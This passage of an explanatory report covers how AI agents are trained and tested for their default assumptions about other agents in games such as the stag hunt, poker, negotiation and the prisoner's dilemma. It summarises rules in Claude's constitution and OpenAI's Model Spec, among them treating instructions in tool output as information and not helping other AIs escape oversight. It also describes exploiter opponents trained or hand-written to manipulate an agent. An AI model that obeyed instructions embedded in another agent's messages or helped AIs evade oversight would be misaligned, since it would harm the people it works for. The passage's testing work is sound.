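A draw in tic-tac-toe, for example, is a better result for the second player than for the first, who has the advantage.

The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7 percent in Leduc hold'em, a harder form of poker, and by 22.9 percent in the larger version of Hanabi. To see whether self-play mattered, Yuan and colleagues also trained models against a fixed expert. The table shows scores for the models trained only on tic-tac-toe. Where there are two numbers, the first is for moving first and the second for moving second.

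| Game | After self-play | After training against a fixed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3, 32.1 | 88.0, 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7, 14.9 | 20.4, 5.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2, 3.4 | 63.2, 28.8 |
| Leduc hold'em | 58.4, 27.7 | 47.4, 35.6 |
| Small Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Larger Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

Training against a fixed expert led to better tic-tac-toe play than self-play did, but self-play carried over better to most of the other games. The poker results are mixed, since the model trained against the expert did better when it moved second. A model trained against a fixed expert in Kuhn poker scored exactly zero in every other game, which looks more like a failure to produce valid moves than a wrong belief about opponents.

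These results are better evidence of general skill than of a useful default. In the competitive games, the model played against strong search programs or equilibrium strategies. But in Hanabi it played only with copies of itself, so its score can't show whether it would cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the Hanabi-trained model looked for intentions behind its partner's moves. After a hint about its only red card, it considered whether the partner wanted it to play that card. Later, when an assistant working with it on a physics problem left out the word that ends the conversation, the model interpreted the omission as doubt about the answer. This interpretation can help when a partner intends the omission as a signal, but a stranger may have forgotten the word.

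When several copies of a model worked on a question together, training the model on all three games raised the average score on mathematics and science tests from 72.5 to 76.0 percent in a debate system and from 79.1 to 82.2 percent in a cooperative one. The largest gain, 10 percentage points on a mathematics competition, comes from three more correct answers out of 30. Yuan and colleagues write that competitive training helped most in the debate system and cooperative training in the cooperative one. But the poker-trained and Hanabi-trained models tied in the cooperative system, at 81.5 percent, so it's not clear that each game taught a matching attitude towards partners.

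### Putting the assumption in writing

A developer can also state the assumption in words and train a model on the text. For example, the training examples could show an agent describing what it expects from a seller and then bidding accordingly. The examples need to include the bid, because a model can describe another agent correctly and still use that information poorly, as the sellers did in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations. Training only on descriptions might change how the model describes other agents without changing how it acts toward them.

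Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains them partly on a long statement of how it wants them to behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude to give weight to the instructions of its "principals", which are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. An agent on the other side of a negotiation is not normally one of these. Several of the document's rules apply to such agents:

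- Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, though it may keep information to itself.
- It should not help other AIs, including copies of Claude, to escape human oversight or behave unsafely in other ways.
- It should report such behaviour by other AIs to the appropriate people if asked.

Claude should also be courteous to agents that are not its principals if they are courteous too, according to a passage of the constitution reproduced in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*. Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions and should judge from context how to treat them. This strategy resembles tit for tat, with courtesy as the natural first move.

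These rules govern conduct and leave most of the prediction to the model. If Claude were buying the pump, it could not invent a rival offer of 65, but it could keep quiet about the pump's value of 110 dollars. The rules don't specify whether it should expect an ask of 70 or 80, or what it should expect from a copy of itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that the document doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory, under which an agent treats its choice as the output of a function that others may also be computing. That theory could justify the same-choice default between copies.

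OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The company released a new version on 29 October 2026 and described it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises its chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

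The first version, from 2024, also covered text from outside this chain. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, it required models to treat quoted text and tool output as untrusted, and any instructions in them as information. If a seller's message reached the buyer through a tool and told it to bid 80, the buyer would not have to obey, but it would still have to decide whether to believe a claim that the pump costs 75 to supply. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz judged the October version similar to the one before it in philosophy and practice.

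### Whether models follow the documents

Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the ideals in Anthropic's constitution. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models followed the version of the Model Spec in force in March 2026. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the document, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each response five times. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, o3 80 percent, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and was also the grader, so its grading could have been biased towards its own style of answer, although people had checked the grading instructions against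 sample responses.

Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday user requests and did not include tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Their scores are therefore only weak evidence about how a model would treat another company's agent, especially one trying to manipulate it.

There is better evidence that models can follow a short written default in their prompt, as Hayler and colleagues' models did in the cat-or-dog game. But a prompt instruction differs from a long document used in training, and those models had no reason to exploit each other.

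### When a default becomes known or shared

A default that works for one agent may stop working when other agents find out about it. A different default may be useless to the first agent that holds it but valuable once many do. The table shows both effects in Weis and colleagues' game, using average payoffs per round over 100 rounds.

| Trained behaviour | With constant defectors | With a copy of itself | With an opponent that knows it and responds best |
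|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | −0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |

An agent that always cooperates does well only while every partner is like it. Tit for tat loses almost nothing by being known, because its best-informed opponent can only defect in the last round. It also pays off when few others use it. In a population where everyone else always defects, tit for tat does better than constant defection once the share of players using it is above

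1/(n − 1),

where n is the number of rounds. That is about 1 percent for 100 rounds and 11 percent for ten. If the players meet only once or twice, it never pays.

Even a single conversation might count as part of a longer game because, as Askell and colleagues write, Claude talks with so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where one dishonest act can damage trust in later conversations. A reputation for honesty can also help a negotiator. If the seller knows that the buyer doesn't lie, the buyer can announce that it will bid 70. The seller's best response is then to ask 70, which gives the buyer a gain of 40, its best possible result. But the seller must be able to tell which model it is dealing with, and the model must actually have the reputation its developer wants for it.

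In the stag hunt, a developer can't succeed alone. Suppose two companies each supply 40 percent of the hunters, and all the others hunt hare, which yields 3. If only one company trains its agents to expect cooperation and hunt stag, those agents average 1.6. If both do, their agents average 3.2. But if the training works on only nine in ten of these agents, 72 percent of all hunters will hunt stag, and hunting hare will again yield more. Each company therefore needs stronger evidence about the other's training than a published document.

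Wide use also creates a risk that a developer can't see during training. Anyone with enough access to a model can hold it fixed and train an opponent against it, as Weis and colleagues did in their second step. An agent that always looks for its best response would accept 0.43 a round while an extorter takes 1.29. If the agent refused to cooperate on those terms, both would earn nothing, and the extorter would do better to offer full cooperation. Askell and colleagues make a related argument, favouring firm rules where a lack of commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model.

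Such a refusal deters extortion only if opponents know about it in advance, so the developer has to make it public. The pump buyer's default, however, works better if it is kept secret, because sellers who learn that the buyer always bids 80 will ask for 80.

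## Testing which assumption an agent holds

A developer who has trained an agent to hold a particular default can't check it from a single choice, because different defaults can produce the same choice at different depths of reasoning. In the guessing game, where the target is two-thirds of the average guess, an agent guesses 22.2 if it starts from an average of 50 and takes two steps, starts from 33.3 and takes one, or starts from 75 and takes three.

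### Separating the default from the depth

Changing the target can distinguish these agents. If the target is half the average, they guess 12.5, 16.7 and 9.4. An agent that starts from a default of d and takes k steps guesses d × p^k when the target is p times the average, so its guesses at two values of p are enough to work out d and k.

The calculation assumes that the agent keeps the same default and depth when p changes, and people may not. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeated Burchardi and Penczynski's experiment with messages between teammates. Of 72 students, 35 revealed what they thought players who didn't reason about others would choose. The average was 57.6, and only 13 students assumed exactly 50. Burchardi and Penczynski, who also found an average above 50, suggested that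 the fraction two-thirds itself raises people's defaults. If so, changing p could change the default that the tester is trying to measure.

The starting points also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21. A student who starts one standard deviation above the average and takes three steps guesses 23.4, while one who starts one standard deviation below and takes one step guesses 24.2. A researcher who assumes that everyone starts from 50 would conclude that both students took about two steps.

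Players can also be wrong about how others behave when those others don't reason strategically. Wang and colleagues also used the rearranged 11–20 game, where a choice of 19 is nine steps from a default of 20 but only one step from a uniform default. Of the 31 students who didn't reason about the other team, 12 suggested 20 and eight suggested 19. The students who did reason held beliefs about non-reasoning players that matched neither these choices nor the textbook assumption that they all choose 20. Observing how a population behaves therefore doesn't show what its members assume about each other.

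In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) found the same difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players may both defect in every round, one because it expects its opponent to pick a strategy at random and the other because it expects its opponent to always defect. To tell such players apart, Gill and Rosokha had 394 students choose one of ten strategies in each of 25 games. In the first and last games, the students also reported how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy. The researchers classified a student as level 1 only if the reported beliefs were close to uniform and the chosen strategy was close to a best response to those beliefs.

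The classification depends on the tolerance used to decide what counts as close. If it is too strict, few students fit either level 1 or level 2, and if it is too loose, many fit both. Gill and Rosokha chose the tolerance that placed the most students in exactly one of the two levels. This let them classify a substantial share of the students, and they found more students at level 2 in the last game than in the first.

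### The switching-point test

A tester can measure an agent's default in a stag hunt from its choices alone. Suppose hunting stag together still pays each hunter 4, but hare pays a sure amount h instead of 3. The tester raises h from 0 to 4 and records where the agent switches from stag to hare. If the agent thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q, stag is worth 4q on average, so the agent switches when h reaches 4q, and dividing the switching point by 4 gives q. The agent switches at 0 under a worst-case default, at 2 under a uniform default, and at 4 under a cooperative default, which assumes the other will do its part in hunting stag.

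If h changes for both hunters, the result doesn't depend on depth. A level-1 agent hunts stag when h is below 4q. A level-2 agent expects this and does the same, as does an agent at any higher level.

To test whether an agent takes more than one step of reasoning, a second version changes only the agent's own payoff for hare, while the other hunter still gets 3 for hare and thinks the agent does too. A level-1 agent still switches when its hare payoff is 4q. A level-2 agent predicts that the other will hunt stag if q is above 75 percent and hare if it is below, so it switches at 4 in the first case and at 0 in the second. An agent that switches at 2 in the first version of the test and at 0 in the second therefore has a uniform default and takes at least two steps.

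In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) ran such a test on groups of 4, 7 or 10 people. Each person chose between a sure payoff, which rose from €1.50 to €15 in ten steps, and an option that paid €15 only if enough of the group also chose it. Most people underestimated the chance of success when they needed a third of the others to join them, and overestimated it when they needed two-thirds or all of them.

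The switching point can be misleading if the agent cares about more than its own average payoff. The table shows two examples. The risk-averse agent values a payoff at its square root, so a 70 percent chance of 4 is worth the same to it as a sure 1.96. The generous agent counts the other hunter's payoff at half the value of its own, which makes it more reluctant to leave a partner to hunt stag alone.

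| Agent | Its belief that the other hunts stag | Switching point | Belief the tester would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its own average payoff | 70% | 2.8 | 70% |
| Risk-averse | 70% | 1.96 | 49% |
| Generous | 50% | 3 | 75% |

Heinemann and colleagues also corrected for risk aversion by offering people a choice between the same sure payoffs and a lottery that paid €15 with a probability of two-thirds. With a language model, a tester can correct for generosity as well by stating the probability that the other hunter will choose stag. If a model switches at 3 both when the prompt gives that probability as 50 percent and when it gives no probability, the model's own estimate is probably about 50 percent.

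A lottery does not correct for a dislike of depending on other people's choices. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) measured that dislike separately in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* and found that the median participant had none. But most participants were pessimistic about the outcome of the stag hunt and optimistic about the outcome of a market-entry game, where a player does best by doing the opposite of the other player.

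Bruttel and colleagues also point out that each sure payoff h creates a different game. An agent with a population default may expect fewer people to hunt stag as h rises. For example, if it expects a share of 1 − h/8, it switches at h = 2.67, which correctly indicates that it expects 67 percent to hunt stag at that payoff. But at h = 1, it expects 87.5 percent. Bruttel and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the game fixed and asking what sure amount a person would accept instead of playing it.

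The test also needs a game in which another step of reasoning doesn't reverse the choice. Bruttel and colleagues review earlier experiments in which most people switched once in stag hunts but several times in market-entry games.

Researchers have begun to use stag hunts with language models. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) gives an example prompt with the added line "You are risk averse" and predicts that this line will move a model towards hare. A tester could mistake the effect of such an instruction for a belief about the partner. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) compares models' choices with a cutoff like 4q, but notes that a match does not establish that a model holds the corresponding belief.

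### Counting steps from a known default

Zhang and Sarkar designed their experiment, which included the modified demand game, to measure reasoning depth in four language models. They call a game distinguishable up to depth K if each number of reasoning steps from 0 to K leads to a different action. The ordinary demand game fails this condition at depth 2.

Zhang and Sarkar also designed a new game that meets the condition up to depth 9. Five players in a ring each choose a whole number from 1 to 20 and receive that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and 3 extra points for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. Level-0 players choose 20. The best response is 17, then 14, then 11. Against neighbours who choose 11, choosing 8 pays 18 points, choosing 20 pays 20 and choosing 18 pays 21, so the next number is 18. The full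 sequence is

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

after which it returns to 20. A model that only noticed the pattern and kept subtracting 3 would choose 8 at the fourth step, which reveals the shortcut. In the other three games, a model could get almost every answer right by continuing a simple pattern.

The models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct answers took one to ten steps. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In another, the model received 30 of the opponent's past actions and had to infer its level from them. The table shows the share of correct answers, using the least noisy version of the past actions.

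| Game | Level stated: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level stated: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro | Level inferred from play: all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction in which both bidders pay | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Modified demand game | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring game | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one step short when the correct answer took more than four steps. In every game, more than 90 percent of its answers were within one step of the correct one. The prompts described lower-level opponents in words but identified higher-level ones by number, and the shortfall began where the wording changed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra depth or the new wording caused the shortfall.

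The scoring method partly explains the very low scores in the last column. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past actions with some randomness but counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to the opponent's most likely action. In the demand game, the "correct" demand against a level-3 opponent is 16, which would earn about 5.7 on average against the actions their formula generates, while a demand of 13 would earn about 9.4. In the auction, the "correct" bid against a level-3 opponent is 4, but a bid of 5 would earn more. This could explain why 78 to 90 percent of the auction answers were within one step of the correct one.

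The same problem affects an apparently clear case of models returning to a default. In the 11–20 game, models facing a level-9 opponent almost always identified the opponent's most likely choice as 52. The "correct" response was 50, but in 64 of 80 trials they chose 70, the level-0 action. Because the opponent would choose 52 only about three-quarters of the time, choosing 50 would earn about 68 on average, while choosing 70 would earn 70 for certain. The models may have chosen 70 because its expected payoff was higher.

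When the prompt stated the opponent's level, it also described the level-0 player, for example as a very cautious bidder. The results therefore show how many steps a model can take from a given default, but not which default it would choose. The ring game can't show this either, because a player can reach any number from 11 to 20 from any default in that range by taking enough steps. For example, a player who chooses 14 could have taken two steps from 20 or one step from 17.

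### Looking for beliefs inside a model

A choice reveals a belief only if the agent acts on that belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined the link between belief and action in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These models are open, so researchers can read the numbers the models compute while processing a prompt. The models played repeated games with two actions, a three-player version of Kuhn poker, and a word game called The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide this from the others.

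Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal numbers, to predict facts the model had to infer, such as how often its opponent chose each action. They also asked the model for these facts directly, and the probes were more accurate than its answers in four of the five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, which required a different kind of readout.

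A powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself from the game's history. To check for this, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the history and payoffs alone. This second formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's frequencies, which requires little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the model must have computed some of that information.

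This method would need a change to measure a default. A default matters most before the opponent has acted, when nothing in the prompt indicates which randomly generated opponent the model is facing. A probe trained at that point to predict the truth about the opponent would learn only the average opponent in its training data. A tester could instead train the probe to predict the model's stated expectation. Sobotka and colleagues did this for other purposes and found the models' stated beliefs easier to decode than the truth. However, such a probe would also reproduce any errors in what the model reports.

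The models' beliefs also responded less to the opponent's actions as the game went on. In one version of the repeated game, the opponent was one of two types. The first chose action A 28 percent of the time, and the second chose it 63 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 2.25. The probes' early estimates changed by about the right amount, but later changes were too small. By round 10, the correlation between the actual changes and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its starting value. A model that updates its beliefs correctly in a five-round test may therefore react too little in a longer game.

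To test whether the decoded beliefs affected choices, the researchers shifted the models' activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief. In the repeated games, this moved choices in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss 20B was near chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed choices much more, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs.

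In about 95 percent of the two-action games, the models would have earned more on average by choosing the best response to the decoded belief. Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90 percent when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. A tester who doesn't swap the labels could mistake this preference for a belief about the opponent.

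The gap between beliefs and choices is smaller in some newer models. In two-action games, GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its stated beliefs only 8.5 percent of the time, but this rose to 28.1 percent in games with three actions. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed little preference for particular letters. Such models' choices are probably better evidence of their beliefs, at least in simple games.

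### Unfamiliar partners

Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners shows whether its default assumption still works outside training. These partners need to differ in kind from the training partners, because a new partner from the same family may behave in a familiar way. For example, if a buyer trained with sellers that always ask the same price, the tester could add sellers that alternate between prices or react to the buyer's last bid.

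The first round shows what the agent assumes about a stranger, and later rounds show how firmly it holds that assumption. Suppose a pump buyer starts with a 90 percent expectation that the seller will ask 70, but the seller always asks 80. If the buyer takes n rounds to switch to bidding 80, it gives its default the weight of roughly 20n earlier sales, or about 100 sales for a switch after five rounds.

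Average scores can hide a serious failure. If nine out of ten partners hunt stag, a stag hunter averages 3.6, more than the 3 it would get from hare, but it gets nothing with the tenth partner. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of a failed hunt, so a tester should report the worst results as well as the average. Even an agent that does well with 30 randomly chosen partners could still fail with almost 10 percent of the population, because a failure rate that high would produce no failures in about one such test in 20.

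### Opponents trained to exploit the agent

In an exploiter test, the tester stops the agent's training and trains an opponent against it, as Weis and colleagues did to produce extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the opponent's objective. In the pump sale, a seller that maximises its own payoff against a buyer that always bids 70 will ask 70, which shows what self-interested opponents are likely to do once they know the buyer's strategy. To measure exploitability, the tester must train a seller that minimises the buyer's payoff, and that seller will ask 80.

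An exploiter can prove that an agent has a weakness, but if it finds none, the agent may still have one. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent repeats the cycle rock, paper, scissors. An exploiter that can't remember earlier rounds will average a score of 0 and miss the pattern, while one that remembers the last move can win every round. Testers should try exploiters with different amounts of memory and training, and check whether the agent's losses are still growing when the test ends. If the developer used a restricted Nash response to limit the agent's losses, an exploiter that wins more than that limit has revealed an error in the training or in the simplified game used for it.

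Testers can also write an opponent by hand to exploit a suspected weakness. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to decode from the model's internal numbers, and the middle moves were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could cooperate at the start, defect in the middle and cooperate again near the end. They didn't test this strategy, and a move that is hard to decode may still affect the model's choice.

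### An audit sequence

A tester can combine these methods in the following order, so that the earlier results help to interpret the later ones.

1. **State the other player's probabilities and vary the payoffs.** This shows whether the agent acts sensibly on a belief and how far risk aversion or generosity moves its switching point. Repeat the test with the action labels swapped. An agent may still act differently on a belief that it forms by itself.
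2. **Remove the probabilities and find the switching point again.** Change the sure payoff for both hunters first, then for the agent alone. The result applies to one game, and the agent may use another default in a negotiation.
3. **Change the description of the other player.** Compare a person, another company's agent and a copy of the agent. A model may react to the word "copy" in a prompt but fail to recognise a real copy from its behaviour.
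4. **Count the steps in a distinguishable game.** Give the agent a level-0 action to start from, and score its answer against everything the opponent might do. This measures how deeply the agent can reason when asked, which may be deeper than it reasons in ordinary use.
5. **Ask the agent what it expects, and use probes if its internal numbers are available.** A disagreement with the earlier steps shows that at least one of the measurements is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can describe a belief correctly without using it.
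6. **Contradict the default during play.** Count the rounds before the agent changes its behaviour, in long games as well as short ones. An agent that adapts to an obvious change may miss a gradual one.
7. **Test it with unfamiliar partners, then with trained exploiters.** These tests can reveal costly behaviour even if the earlier steps misidentified the default. They can still miss rare partners and stronger exploiters.

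The audit applies only to the version of the agent the tester examined. A new system prompt can change what a language model assumes about others without further training, so the developer should repeat at least the second and last steps after each change.
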